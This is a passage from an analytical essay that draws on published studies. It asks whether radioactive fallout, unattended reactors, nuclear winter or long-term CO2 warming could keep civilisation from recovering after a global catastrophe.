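In Belarus, where about 70 percent of the fallout landed, 922,000 people lived in officially contaminated areas at the start of 2026, down from 2.2 million in 1986. The government official who gave these figures, quoted in Pozirk's *Belarus’ population living in contaminated areas decreases by 8,000 in 2025* (2026), also said the country had reclaimed more than 20,000 hectares. In April 2026 the government removed about 940 hectares in the Gomel region from the exclusion zone, according to Nasha Niva's *Almost one and a half thousand hectares in the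 Gomel region* (2026).

The Belarusian state wants the land back in economic use, so its decisions are not neutral evidence of safety. But 20,000 hectares is only 200 square kilometres, a modest result after forty years of work by a functioning state with laboratories and fertiliser.

According to UNSCEAR's latest evaluation of public exposure, approved in 2024, people living around Chernobyl receive between tens of microsieverts (thousandths of a millisievert) and a few millisieverts a year. People in the parts of the Fukushima area that Japan did not evacuate receive at most 0.3 mSv a year. Most of these doses are smaller than the natural average of 3.0 mSv. Australia's natural average is 1.7 mSv, according to *Australian experts contribute to global radiation report* (2026), an announcement from ARPANSA, the country's radiation-protection agency.

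These doses make the contaminated regions look safer than they are, because governments keep people out of the worst places. Japan has reopened most of the land it evacuated, but a figure for municipalities that were never ordered to evacuate leaves out the land that is still closed.

The worst health effects at Chernobyl came from early exposure. The Spectator Australia reports that 28 firefighters and emergency workers died of acute radiation sickness within months. Iodine-131 reached children through milk and later caused thyroid cancers. The iodine decayed within a few months, so anyone who moved in a year later would have avoided it.

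According to the UN Information Service's summary, UNSCEAR's 2013 report found much lower health risks from Fukushima than from Chernobyl and expected no discernible rise in cancer. There could still be some cases, too few to distinguish from ordinary cancer rates, but a large effect would be harder to miss. Japan's monitoring programme follows 210,000 current and former residents of evacuated areas and offers thyroid scans to 360,000 people who were 18 or younger at the time of the accident, according to France's nuclear safety authority (ASNR, 2026).

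Workers at the plant received higher doses. Adnkronos' *53,000 Fukushima N-Plant Workers Receive High Radiation* reports an average dose of 21.6 mSv in the 2010 fiscal year and 1.7 mSv in 2025. The authorities have recognised 17 cancers among the workers as job-related.

Animals live in both areas. The Chernobyl exclusion zone is now one of Europe's largest nature reserves, and UNSCEAR expected the effects on wildlife at Fukushima to be local and temporary. Animals also benefit from the absence of farmers and hunters, so their presence doesn't prove that the radiation is harmless to them. UNSCEAR considers a new evaluation of radiation's effects on wildlife urgent. Still, plants and animals reproduce on land that people have abandoned, which matters for the question of recovery.

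### Unsafe land and uninhabitable land

The United States limits the public's exposure to artificial radiation to 1 mSv a year, a third of the average natural exposure. A government that can rehouse its citizens may sensibly ban farming on land that exceeds this limit, but starving survivors would probably farm it.

A common rule of thumb in radiation protection is that 1,000 mSv, received slowly, adds about 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer. Land that exposed its residents to 20 mSv a year would deliver that dose in fifty years. This would be serious harm, and no modern government would accept it as normal. But most of the deaths would come after people had raised their children, and pre-industrial populations grew even when a third or more of children died young. To make land unable to support a population, radiation would have to kill people before they could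 reproduce, make many of them infertile, or ruin the crops. The doses that residents around Chernobyl now receive are far too small to do that.

### Fallout from a large nuclear war

Simple arithmetic can overstate the reach of fallout so much that it seems able to cover the world. Pittock and colleagues' realistic estimate was that fallout from a one-megaton weapon could give a lethal 48-hour dose across 1,300 square kilometres. They calculated that the area could be 50,000 square kilometres, nearly forty times larger, if all the radioactivity landed one hour after the explosion in a perfectly even layer. About 100 such weapons would then cover Europe. They thought this assumption implausible because much of the radioactivity stays in the air for longer than an hour, and what falls is concentrated near the explosion.

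They estimated that a full war of more than 5,000 megatons would spread lethal early fallout over about 7 percent of the land in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union, assuming that nobody took shelter. This estimate was uncertain by a factor of several. A separate scenario, designed to do the most harm to people, assumed one-megaton surface explosions on about 1,000 American population centres. In that scenario, about 20 percent of the country and nearly all of the northeast received a dose of 500 rads in one week.

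Rodriguez started from a higher estimate, that a 10,000-megaton war would leave lethal fallout on 30 percent of the Northern Hemisphere's land. She scaled it down to present American and Russian arsenals of about 2,500 megatons, which gave 7.5 percent. She calls the scaling naive and warns that even a small area could contain many people, since 95 percent of humanity lives on 10 percent of the land.

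Philippe and Stepanov (2023), in *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks*, modelled strikes on China's new missile silos and found that winds could carry lethal fallout hundreds of kilometres. In Scientific American's *Who Would Take the Brunt of an Attack*, Philippe's simulations of an attack on American silos predicted several million deaths from acute radiation, even if people had warning and sheltered for at least four days. Such an attack would also contaminate fertile farmland for years.

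The sevenfold rule shows why the land would take years to recover. If a place on the edge of the lethal zone gave an unsheltered person 450 rads in the first two days, a year later it would give somewhat less than 300 mSv a year, about a hundred times the natural average. The land would be hazardous to farm, but people could cross it, salvage from it and eventually return.

Doses would be much lower outside the zones of early fallout. For their large-war scenario, Pittock and colleagues estimated an average external dose over fifty years of 10 to 20 rads in the Northern Hemisphere and 0.5 to 1 rad in the Southern. The northern figure is about what people receive from natural sources in the same period (15 rads, at 3 mSv a year). Contaminated food might roughly double the northern dose, and some places would get several times the average. Smoke in the atmosphere would lower the northern dose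 by about 15 percent and raise the southern one slightly.

These estimates are old. The National Academies' report on the environmental effects of nuclear war, which the US Congress commissioned, does not update them because fallout was outside its scope.

Maps of where fallout would land can easily mislead, because fallout can reach land without making it uninhabitable. In Columbia University's *Under the Nuclear Cloud*, a model of the silo attack puts most people in the contiguous United States in areas where the average dose exceeds the public limit of 1 mSv a year. Exceeding that limit is a reasonable definition of an emergency, but it doesn't mean the whole country would be uninhabitable. *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests* (2023) found that fallout from the first nuclear test reached 46 American states within ten days; people kept farming in all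 of them.

### Reactors with nobody to run them

Bomb fallout contains mostly short-lived isotopes, whereas a reactor accumulates long-lived ones over years. Radiation from a reactor accident is therefore less intense at first but keeps land closed for longer. Pittock and colleagues noted that one reactor and its spent-fuel pond could hold more strontium-90 than a 1,000-megaton attack would produce. Most of that strontium is in the pond, which usually lacks the reactor's heavy containment.

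Rodriguez counts about 440 civilian power reactors worldwide. They have automatic shutdown systems, but fuel stays hot after shutdown, and some designs need backup generators to keep cooling water moving. At Fukushima, a tsunami disabled the generators and three reactors melted down. After a collapse, generators would run out of fuel or break, and nobody would refill the cooling ponds. Rodriguez thinks some meltdowns are very plausible after a large nuclear war, but she doubts they would be widespread. She says she doesn't have a good sense of how likely the safety systems are to fail, and her review of radiation took only two to three hours.

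This estimate therefore assumes that all 440 reactors fail. If each closed as much land as the Chernobyl exclusion zone, the total would be about 1.8 million square kilometres, a little over 1 percent of the world's land. If each contaminated 125,000 square kilometres, the total would be 55 million, more than a third of the world's land. The second total is too high because plumes from neighbouring reactors would overlap or drift out to sea, although it could prove too low if burning fuel ponds released more caesium than Chernobyl did. But most of those 55 million square kilometres would resemble the contaminated parts of Belarus where people live now, and the rest of the world's land would have received much less fallout.

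### The cobalt bomb

In a 1950 radio discussion, the physicist Leo Szilard warned that hydrogen bombs could be made to spread enough long-lasting radioactivity to kill everyone on Earth. He wanted to show where the arms race could lead. Such a weapon became known as a cobalt bomb, after the radioactive isotope cobalt-60, and no country is publicly known to have built one.

Cobalt-60 is a poor candidate for blocking recovery over the long term, because its half-life is only 5.3 years. Land that started a thousand times above an acceptable level of contamination would need about 53 years to reach that level, and land that started a million times above it would need about 105. Cobalt-60 is still more frightening than ordinary fallout, because people can't easily shelter for several decades, as they can for two weeks. If a weapon that spread it ended civilisation for good, it would do so by killing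 everyone within a generation or two, rather than by keeping land contaminated. If people survived in a clean region, their descendants could resettle the rest.

### Could contamination cover every refuge?

The strongest argument that radioactive contamination could make a catastrophe unrecoverable starts with a war that deliberately targets nuclear facilities. Pittock and colleagues added 100 reactors, 100 spent-fuel stores and a reprocessing plant to the targets of their 5,300-megaton war. They assumed that each explosion vaporised everything inside its target and carried it into the sky, which a number of researchers thought highly improbable. Neglect could do far less than this, because an abandoned reactor has no nuclear fireball to lift its fuel.

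The table converts the fifty-year totals into yearly averages. The last column is a stress test that multiplies the release from the facilities by ten, to allow for a larger nuclear industry and fuller fuel stores.

| Latitude | Weapons only | Weapons and facilities | Facilities' release ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–50° north | 6.6 mSv a year | 19 | 130 |
| 10–30° north | 1.4 | 5.6 | 44 |
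| 10° north to 10° south | 0.2 | 1.0 | 9 |
| 30–50° south | 0.2 | 0.5 | 4 |

In the last column, the dose in the north is 130 mSv a year. If the rule of thumb for cancer holds at doses that high, it implies that about a third of people would die from the radiation. Food supplies would suffer even in the milder case. An earlier study cited by Pittock and colleagues found that an attack on American nuclear plants could push strontium over the permissible level across about 60 percent of US grain-growing capacity. Survivors in the north might be sick, short of safe food and unable to tell good fields from bad ones, all of which would raise their extinction rate.

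The argument fails in the Southern Hemisphere. Even with the tenfold release, the average dose at the latitudes of New Zealand and southern Australia is 4 mSv a year. Tripling it to allow for contaminated food gives 12 mSv, about what people receive in the places with the most natural radiation. Doses in local hot spots could be ten times higher, but not all survivors would live in them. The south gets much less contamination because most of the targets are in the north and air mixes slowly between the hemispheres, which gives the radioactivity time to fall out or decay before it crosses the equator. Southern reactors could add to the dose if they failed, but there are few, and Australia has only one small research reactor.

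Radiation would make the southern refuges unusable too only if someone contaminated them directly and on a much larger scale than in any of these scenarios. Otherwise, people there could start rebuilding without waiting for the caesium to decay, while much of the north remained dangerous to farm for generations.

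## Does a nuclear winter last long enough to block recovery?

A nuclear winter would threaten the southern refuges more than fallout would. Most fallout decays or drops out of the air before it can cross the equator, but soot stays high in the atmosphere for years and spreads over both hemispheres. Harvests could fail on several continents at once. But the cold would end much sooner than caesium contamination, because in most simulations sunlight returns to normal within about ten years of the war.

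### From burning cities to failed harvests

Nuclear explosions start fires across cities, and the heat carries smoke upwards. How long the smoke lasts depends on how high it gets. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and contact with the ground remove most particles within about a week, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The stratosphere, which begins about 7 kilometres up at the poles and 20 kilometres up at the equator, is too dry for rain, so particles there can last from one to several years.

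Smoke can reach the stratosphere even if the fire lifts it only part of the way. Soot absorbs sunlight and heats the surrounding air, which rises and carries the soot with it. Smoke from the Australian wildfires of 2019–2020 rose from 14 to 30 kilometres in this way between January and March. The firestorm caused by the 1943 bombing of Hamburg sent smoke to an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres, about the height at which this kind of lifting can begin.

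Land under the soot cools within weeks because the top layer of soil stores only about as much heat as a metre of seawater. The upper ocean mixes to a depth of nearly 70 metres and takes roughly a decade to respond, so global cooling peaks two to four years after the war, although the sky is darkest in the first year. Land also warms faster than the sea once the light returns.

Less water evaporates from colder seas, so less rain falls. Large volcanic eruptions, such as Pinatubo in 1991, have had the same effect on a smaller scale, especially in monsoon regions.

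The soot also damages the ozone layer, because heating the stratosphere speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone. The National Academies describe one simulation of a very large war in which as much as 75 percent of the world's ozone disappeared over about 15 years. Starting about eight years after the war, the surface got 10 to 20 percent more ultraviolet light for about four years. Farmers returning to their fields as the sky cleared would be the most exposed.

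### How cold, and for how long?

As a rule of thumb for small amounts of soot, the National Academies say each million tonnes cools the planet by about 0.27°C at the peak. Five million tonnes would block about 5 percent of normal sunlight in the second year and cool the planet by 1.4°C.

The rule overestimates the cooling from larger amounts of soot. For 150 million tonnes, the usual figure for a war between the United States and Russia, it gives about 40°C of cooling. Simulations give about 10°C or less, because the first tens of millions of tonnes block much of the light, leaving less for the rest to block.

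Three studies cover the range of estimates. Reisner and colleagues (2018) simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found little soot in the stratosphere. Robock and colleagues (2007) simulated a war between the superpowers with a NASA climate model. Coupe and colleagues (2019) repeated that scenario with a newer model. In *Nuclear Winter Update*, Schiff calls this a replay of the original nuclear-winter study of 1983.

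| Simulation | Soot (million tonnes) | Peak global cooling | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reisner and colleagues | 0.8 | about 0.2°C | about 7 years or less |
| Several models of an India–Pakistan war | 5 | 1.4°C | 7–10 years for sunlight, up to 15 for Arctic sea ice |
| Robock and colleagues | 150 | 7–8°C | still about 4°C colder after ten years |
| Coupe and colleagues | 150 | about 9°C | soot clears sooner than in the 2007 model |

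The 0.2°C comes from the rule of thumb, and the 9°C comes from a closely related simulation in *A new ocean state after nuclear winter*, a conference abstract. Participants in Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) noted that in some scenarios the temperature drops more than it did in the last ice age.

Burning more cities would lengthen the winter, but surprisingly slowly. Suppose that the same fraction of the remaining soot falls out each year. The time it takes for an amount *M* to fall to some tolerable amount *M*₀ is then

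*T* = τ · ln(*M*/*M*₀),

where τ is the time in which the soot falls to about 37 percent of its starting amount. For five million tonnes, models put τ anywhere from two or three years to about eight. Falling from 150 million tonnes to 5 million takes 3.4τ, which is 8.5 years if τ is 2.5 and 27 years if it is 8. The 27 years is a stress test, since it applies the slowest removal rate from a small war to a very large one. Ten times as much soot would add only 2.3τ, or between 6 and 18 years. A nuclear winter can't last for centuries simply because the war was bigger, although a second war could restart it.

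Asteroid research gives a rough check on this. *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth* simulated up to 2,600 million tonnes of soot from the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Global temperature fell by 8 to 11°C within a few years and gradually recovered over the next ten. With 200 million tonnes, the same model cooled by only 2 to 3°C, far less than the 9°C that the nuclear simulation produced with 150 million. Some of the asteroid soot started in the troposphere, where rain removed it, which may explain part of the gap. Modelling choices seem to heavily affect how cold it gets, but have much less effect on how long the cold lasts.

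A nuclear winter may last somewhat longer than several studies project. According to the National Academies, the atmospheric model used in those studies moves air through the stratosphere faster than observations imply, so it may also remove smoke too quickly.

### The argument over soot

Scientists disagree most about how much soot burning cities would put into the stratosphere. Robock's collaborators usually assume that about 100 burning targets in India and Pakistan would produce 6.25 million tonnes of soot, and that rain would remove 20 percent, leaving 5 million. Reisner's group, at the Los Alamos nuclear-weapons laboratory, simulated how a fire would spread and how its smoke would rise, and estimated that about 0.8 million tonnes would reach the stratosphere.

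Critics objected that the Los Alamos model could not reproduce the firestorms of the Second World War. In a 2019 follow-up with much more fuel, the model produced a firestorm, but the group still did not find that much soot would reach the stratosphere. Combustion is very hard to simulate, so this exchange has left the dispute largely unsettled.

Wagman and colleagues (2020), at another American weapons laboratory, varied the height of the smoke. Fires that lifted it only 2 to 4 kilometres had a negligible effect on the climate, while hotter fires had a larger effect. They took the 5 million tonnes as an input, however, so we can't judge from their results whether that amount is realistic.

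The National Academies estimate that the Australian wildfires produced 7.5 million tonnes of fine particles, of which about 1.1 million tonnes reached the stratosphere. After allowing for the uncertainty in both figures, they put the share that reached it at 28 percent, plus or minus 27. That is well below the 80 percent in the standard nuclear scenario, but the comparison is imperfect because not all of the Australian fires produced the storm clouds that carry smoke highest, and forests burn differently from cities.

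The smoke's composition also affects how long the winter lasts. Only about 2.5 percent of the Australian wildfire smoke was black carbon, the dark soot that absorbs sunlight best, and the rest was mostly organic material. Many nuclear simulations assume pure black carbon, which heats up more, rises higher and stays up longer, so they would overestimate the length of the winter if city smoke were like wildfire smoke. But organic particles also block light, and the Australian smoke destroyed ozone through chemistry that the nuclear studies had left out, so correcting the composition could weaken some effects and strengthen others.

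The National Academies' committee did not settle the dispute. It ran no simulations and did not estimate the climate effects of its four war scenarios, the largest of which uses 2,000 warheads. It found that many earlier studies had assumed far more warheads than countries now have, and that a country would be more likely to fire about half of its arsenal than all of it. The committee considers the climate system relatively well understood, and fires, targeting and human responses much less so. It wants research groups to run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results.

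The UN General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel in December 2024 to produce a second official assessment, which is due in 2027 according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The panel must present interim results before then, on what Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes as an extremely tight budget.

Nobody yet knows whether a war with today's arsenals could put 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. But if even that much soot would not prevent recovery, this uncertainty matters less for judging recovery than for estimating deaths.

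### Who could still grow food?

The best-known famine estimates come from Xia and colleagues (2022). As *Extinction of the human species* reports them, more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States that produced 150 million tonnes of soot. Both figures are estimates of how many people would lack food by the end of the second year if international trade stopped and farmers did not switch to hardier crops or new kinds of food.

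Better planning could save many of those people. But a collapse could make the famine worse than estimated, because modern harvests depend on fuel, fertiliser and spare parts. The 2 billion figure would be far too high if Reisner's group is right about the soot.

People could get some food without ordinary farming. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which contributed to the UN panel overview *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, works on how to feed people when crops fail. Seaweed is one candidate, and tropical waters would still suit it, according to North Carolina Sea Grant's *how would a nuclear war affect our climate and oceans*. Fish would be less dependable, because their biomass would fall by about 20 percent over ten years, according to the same summary, and people would probably be fishing harder than ever.

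Ordinary farming would survive best in places that are warm to begin with and close to the sea. Rodriguez cites models in which a war between the United States and Russia lowers temperatures by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere and by 5 to 10°C in the Southern Hemisphere and near the equator. She expects farming to remain possible in parts of New Zealand and Australia, and perhaps in South America and Central Africa.

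These places are refuges from the cold mainly because the south has more ocean, which cools slowly and keeps nearby land warmer. Their protection from fallout has a different cause. Land cools two to four times as much as the sea, and continental interiors cool more than coasts. Soot still reaches the south, where it is thickest about two years after the war, and after two or three years the two hemispheres have nearly equal amounts.

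In the simulations with 5 million tonnes of soot, land between 30 and 60 degrees north cools by 1.5 to 5°C in summer, compared with 0.5 to 1.5°C for tropical and southern land. With 150 million tonnes, even the refuges would cool by 5 to 10°C, which would ruin many crops. Farmers there would have less sunlight and probably less rain, and they would have to change what they planted, where and when. Some would fail, but a refuge could sustain a population as long as enough farms succeeded.

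### What outlasts the soot

The ocean takes longer to recover than the atmosphere. Harrison, Rohr and colleagues (2022), in *A New Ocean State After Nuclear War*, studied the ocean in simulations with 5 to 150 million tonnes of soot. As the surface cools, its water becomes denser and sinks, so cold spreads into the deep ocean. The deep water has little contact with the air and warms only slowly when the sunlight returns. The ocean settles into a new state rather than reversing the changes it went through, a behaviour known as hysteresis.

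Rutgers' *Nuclear War Would Rewire the Physical, Biological and Ecological States of Oceans* estimates that after the largest simulated war, the ocean surface would take decades to recover and the deep ocean hundreds of years. Changes to Arctic sea ice would probably last thousands of years, which it calls a "Nuclear Little Ice Age". In these simulations, the ice spreads over another 10 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Canada.

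| Effect of 150 million tonnes of soot | How long it lasts | Main problem for survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Less sunlight | about 10 years | failed harvests |
| Ozone loss | about 15 years | damage to skin, eyes and crops |
| Colder surface ocean | decades | poorer fishing, cooler coasts |
| Altered deep ocean | hundreds of years | indirect effects on fisheries |
| More Arctic sea ice | thousands of years | frozen northern ports |

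The longest-lasting effects of a nuclear winter, which can persist for thousands of years, do the least to prevent civilisation from recovering. Ice in the Arctic would not stop someone from growing wheat in Australia or smelting iron in Brazil.

Damage to marine life is a more serious problem. Gruber (2022), who edited the paper for its journal, writes that the growth of marine plants and algae falls by more than half worldwide and begins to recover after about a decade, but has still not returned to its pre-war level many decades later. In some simulations, though, growth eventually rises well above that level, so a changed ocean isn't necessarily less fertile. Communities that depended on one fishery could still starve if the fish moved or died out.

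The longest estimates are also somewhat uncertain. The National Academies point out that all studies of the ocean's response to nuclear war use versions of a single climate model. In its summary, the committee lists long-lasting ice-age conditions as a possible result of nuclear war, but in its climate chapter it finds "no evidence" of runaway ice growth in simulations with up to 150 million tonnes of soot. In a runaway, ice reflects sunlight, which cools the planet and makes more ice, until the cold no longer depends on the soot. Arctic ice could remain more extensive for a very long time without a runaway.

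Runaway freezing seems to need a much bigger shock than a nuclear war and a colder starting climate. *Impact-induced initiation of Snowball Earth* simulated asteroid impacts in different climates. In an ice-age climate, a 200-billion-tonne scenario left 95 percent of the planet covered in ice after eight years. A 6.6-billion-tonne scenario in the same climate did not, and the extra ice later retreated. In a climate with four times the carbon dioxide, sea ice cover reached only a few percent even in the worst case, then shrank again. The particles in these scenarios aren't directly comparable to soot, but the amounts are far larger than the soot from a nuclear war.

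The real Little Ice Age shows what a milder long cooling could look like. Ice caps grew quickly between 1275 and 1300, after several large volcanic eruptions within 50 years. In a simulation of those eruptions, the Arctic side of the North Atlantic stayed up to about 0.75°C colder for nearly a century. People went hungry in the colder centuries that followed, but Europe still industrialised.

### Could ten years of cold cause a permanent loss?

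In the simple model of waiting and recovery, a nuclear winter barely reduces the chance of recovery. Even at the highest extinction rate considered earlier, 1 in 1,000 a year, survivors would have a 97 percent chance of lasting 27 years. For extinction to be more likely than not within a decade, the rate would have to be about 7 percent a year.

A constant rate is a poor description of a famine, however, because most of the danger comes in the first few years, when stored food runs out and people fight over what remains. Recovery depends on how many people are left when the harvests return and whether they can still support themselves.

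If 5 billion people starved, around 3 billion would remain, minus those the war killed directly. Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere in a range that goes up to 80,000 survivors. For the population to fall that far, the famine would have to kill more than 99.99 percent of the people Xia and colleagues expect to have food. Even if everyone outside Australia and New Zealand died, along with 99 percent of the people there, more than 300,000 would be left.

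The smallest viable population is lower still, and it isn't a sharp limit. Rodriguez gives the example of Ashkenazi Jews, about 10 million of whom are descended from roughly 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their population still grew rapidly.

Even a large number of survivors might not be enough if they were scattered. Rodriguez imagines 800,000 people in 80,000 bands of ten, each far too small to last on its own. She calculates that a band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Rivers, roads and ruined cities would draw people together, so she expects many bands to meet within a generation. Fear of disease or violence could keep them apart for years, but probably not everywhere or for a whole generation.

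She also reports that several experts, including David Denkenberger, then the director of ALLFED, do not expect humanity to fall below a viable number even in extreme sun-blocking scenarios. Her main doubt is whether people would manage to feed themselves without normal farming just because it is technically possible. That doubt is fair, because a method that works in a trial may not help hungry people who have never heard of it.

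The social damage could last far longer than the cold. Survivors who had eaten their seed grain and breeding animals would have little to restart farming with when the weather improved. Many of the people who knew how to run a refinery or a power station would be dead. Rebuilding might take centuries, but soot in the atmosphere would not be preventing it. Most machines and books would still exist after ten years, and people in the refuges could start rebuilding before the north had thawed.

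If the famine killed everyone, that would be extinction, not a failure to recover. A nuclear winter could cause permanent collapse only if it left enough people to outlast the cold but too few to survive the droughts and epidemics of the following centuries. By Rodriguez's estimate, that means tens of thousands of survivors or fewer, out of a population of more than 8 billion. This is possible, but only if the death toll fell within a very narrow range.

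## Could a changed climate keep civilisation from returning for thousands of years?

Soot from a nuclear war would mostly clear within about ten years, but some of the carbon dioxide that people have already released will still be in the air 100,000 years from now. If warming kept people from farming or rebuilding for that long, it would be deadly for a fragile population. Whether it would do so depends on how hot it gets, how steady the weather is and whether any region stays cool enough for crops.

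### Why warming outlasts emissions

The ocean, carbonate minerals and silicate rocks all take carbon dioxide out of the air, but at very different speeds. Archer, Eby and colleagues (2009) compared several models of this process in *Atmospheric Lifetime of Fossil Fuel Carbon Dioxide*. They added 1,000 or 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon to the simulated air all at once and followed it for 10,000 years. The larger amount is roughly what people would release by burning all conventional fossil fuels.

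Carbon dioxide first leaves the air by dissolving in seawater, where it reacts with carbonate ions to form bicarbonate. This leaves room for more gas to dissolve. The process takes centuries because surface water has to mix into the deep sea. The reaction also uses up the carbonate, so the ocean stops absorbing carbon dioxide before the level in the air returns to normal. In the models, about 20 percent of the smaller release and 35 percent of the larger one was still in the air at that point.

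The acidified water then slowly dissolves calcium carbonate, the mineral in chalk and seashells, which restores some of the ocean's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide over 3,000 to 7,000 years. The rest of the carbon dioxide stays in the air until it reacts with silicate rocks. Over 100,000 years or more, rain and warmth break the rocks down, rivers carry the products to the sea, and the carbon ends up in new limestone on the seabed.

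Kaufhold, Willeit and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the lifetime of anthropogenic CO2*, ran a newer model for 100,000 years, with plants, soils and a map of the world's rock types. They described the fall in carbon dioxide after its peak as a sum of three exponential decays:

excess carbon dioxide = *A*₁e^(−*t*/τ₁) + *A*₂e^(−*t*/τ₂) + *A*₃e^(−*t*/τ₃).

Each *A* is the amount that one process removes, and each τ is the time it takes to remove about 63 percent of that amount. Carbon dioxide, like fallout, has no single half-life, because these processes work at different speeds. The times were about 400 to 800 years for the deep ocean, 4,000 to 17,000 for carbonate, and 110,000 to 160,000 for silicate rocks.

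| Time | Share left, Archer and colleagues | Share left, Kaufhold and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | somewhat under half | more than 25% |
| 1,000 years | roughly 20–35% | about 25%, depending on the size of the release |
| 10,000 years | 5–20% of the smaller release, 10–35% of the larger | about 10% |
| 100,000 years | not simulated | about 4% |

The first figure in the table comes from a 2007 report by the IPCC, the UN's climate-science panel, which Archer and colleagues quote. The panel found that half of a carbon dioxide release leaves the atmosphere within 30 years and another 30 percent within a few centuries. Very large releases take longer.

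Much of the carbon dioxide added to the air remains after the ocean and air come into balance, which takes 50 to 200 years. An old IPCC table gave that period as the gas's lifetime, and Archer and colleagues think this partly explains why many people believe it lasts only a century or so. The geological record also points to a longer recovery. Deep-sea sediments indicate that after a large release of carbon warmed the planet about 55 million years ago, the carbon took about 150,000 years to return to normal.

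Temperature falls even more slowly than carbon dioxide, because each doubling of the gas adds about the same amount of warming. If *S* is the warming per doubling and *C* is the concentration in parts per million, then

warming ≈ *S* × log₂(*C*/280),

where 280 is the pre-industrial level. In the largest scenario that Kaufhold and colleagues simulated, the concentration peaks at about 1,820. With a tenth of the emissions left after 10,000 years, it would be about 515. The excess has fallen by 85 percent, but the formula gives only about two-thirds less warming. After 100,000 years, that scenario is still 1.4°C warmer than the pre-industrial climate.

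Estimates differ on how much of the peak warming would remain after 10,000 years. Clark, Shakun and colleagues estimated 60 to 70 percent in *Consequences of twenty-first-century policy for multi-millennial climate and sea-level change* (2016). In the simulations by Kaufhold and colleagues, less than half remains, at least partly because rocks weather faster in their model. For a peak of 7.5°C, the first estimate leaves about 5°C and the second leaves less than 4°C. That difference could determine whether a region is worth farming.

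### Higher seas and a weaker Atlantic current

Clark and colleagues considered four scenarios in which people release between 1,280 and 5,120 billion tonnes of carbon after the year 2000. The planet warms by 2.0 to 7.5°C, and sea level rises by 25 to 52 metres over 10,000 years. Most of the water comes from Antarctica. Greenland keeps some of its ice in the lowest-emission scenario but loses all of it within about 2,500 years in the highest.

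Even the lowest scenario would submerge land where 1.3 billion people lived in 2010. Survivors of a collapse would lose ports, fertile river deltas and many of the ruined cities where they might have found tools and books. Some of this loss could be effectively permanent. Kemp (2023), in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, writes that the West Antarctic ice sheet would probably disappear at around 2°C of warming, and would not regain its present form even if temperatures returned to today's level.

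The sea would rise slowly enough for people to move, though. Clark and colleagues put the fastest rise at 2 to 4 metres a century. After the last ice age, the sea rose about 45 metres in eight thousand years, on average a little over half a metre a century, and people began farming during that time. A rise four to seven times as fast would make it hard to keep a port in one place for long, but it would not stop people from growing grain inland.

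A change in ocean circulation could be more disruptive. The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north, where it cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. In the simulations by Kaufhold and colleagues, larger emissions weaken the circulation more and for longer. With emissions of 5,000 billion tonnes, it does not begin to recover until 200 to 300 years after emissions end. The weaker circulation cools the Northern Hemisphere, which lowers the peak in global temperature. The circulation later becomes stronger than it was before industrialisation.

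In a version of the model that left out carbon uptake by land, the same emissions shut the circulation down for most of the 100,000 years. This was a sensitivity test, not a forecast, since real plants and soils do take up carbon. But the main simulations kept the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets at their present size, and fresh water from melting ice tends to weaken the circulation, so a shutdown could be more likely than the main results suggest. Northern Europe might then cool while the tropics stayed hot, so survivors could not assume that they would always find better farmland by moving north.

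### Did farming need a stable climate?

The case for blocked recovery starts with a puzzle about the past. Modern humans lived through tens of thousands of years of the last ice age without taking up farming, as far as archaeologists can tell. People then began farming independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of its end. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, argue that the climate had made farming impossible until then. (The Holocene is the warm period of the last 11,600 years, and the Pleistocene is the much longer epoch of ice ages before it.)

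They point out that the ice-age climate was dry over large areas and had little carbon dioxide, which plants need to grow. But they think the biggest obstacle was probably how much the climate varied. Ice cores from Greenland record abrupt warmings and coolings, with spikes that lasted only a decade or two. Sediments off California show that water temperature swung by about 8°C during the ice age, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene.

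People who live mainly on a few crops can starve after two bad years, whereas foragers can switch to other foods or move. Suppose a hypothetical village stores enough grain to survive one failed harvest but not two in a row. If each harvest fails independently with probability *p*, the average time until two consecutive failures is (1 + *p*)/*p*² years. That is 110 years at a 10 percent failure rate and about 14 years at 30 percent, so tripling the failure rate makes famine nearly eight times as frequent.

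Richerson and colleagues also think people take a long time to learn to depend on crops. In the Near East, people were gathering wild seeds about 11,000 years ago, probably from the ancestors of wheat and barley. Two thousand years later, their descendants were growing early domesticated varieties in permanent villages such as Jarmo. In an ice age, the climate would have changed many times before this process could finish.

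The timing fits this account well, but it doesn't prove that climate was the cause. People in much of western North America and Australia foraged until recent times, though much of the land seems suitable for farming. Richerson and colleagues treat these as places where ways of life changed more slowly. So a stable climate may have been necessary for farming, but it was not enough to start it everywhere at once.

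The quick return to farming that Rodriguez expects therefore depends on a suitable climate, which survivors might not have after extreme warming. She thinks such warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and that temperatures would take hundreds of thousands of years to return to today's level. If so, humanity might stagnate for millennia.

Survivors would need only a farmable climate, not a full return to today's temperatures, for which hundreds of thousands of years is a reasonable estimate. In Kaufhold and colleagues' largest scenario, warming peaks at 6.4°C and falls below about 3°C in roughly 10,000 years. If farming were possible throughout, survivors would not have to wait. If it became possible only when warming fell below about 3°C, a population with an annual extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 would have a 99 percent chance of surviving the wait, and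 one with an annual risk of 1 in 14,000 would have about a 49 percent chance.

### A hot climate could still be steady

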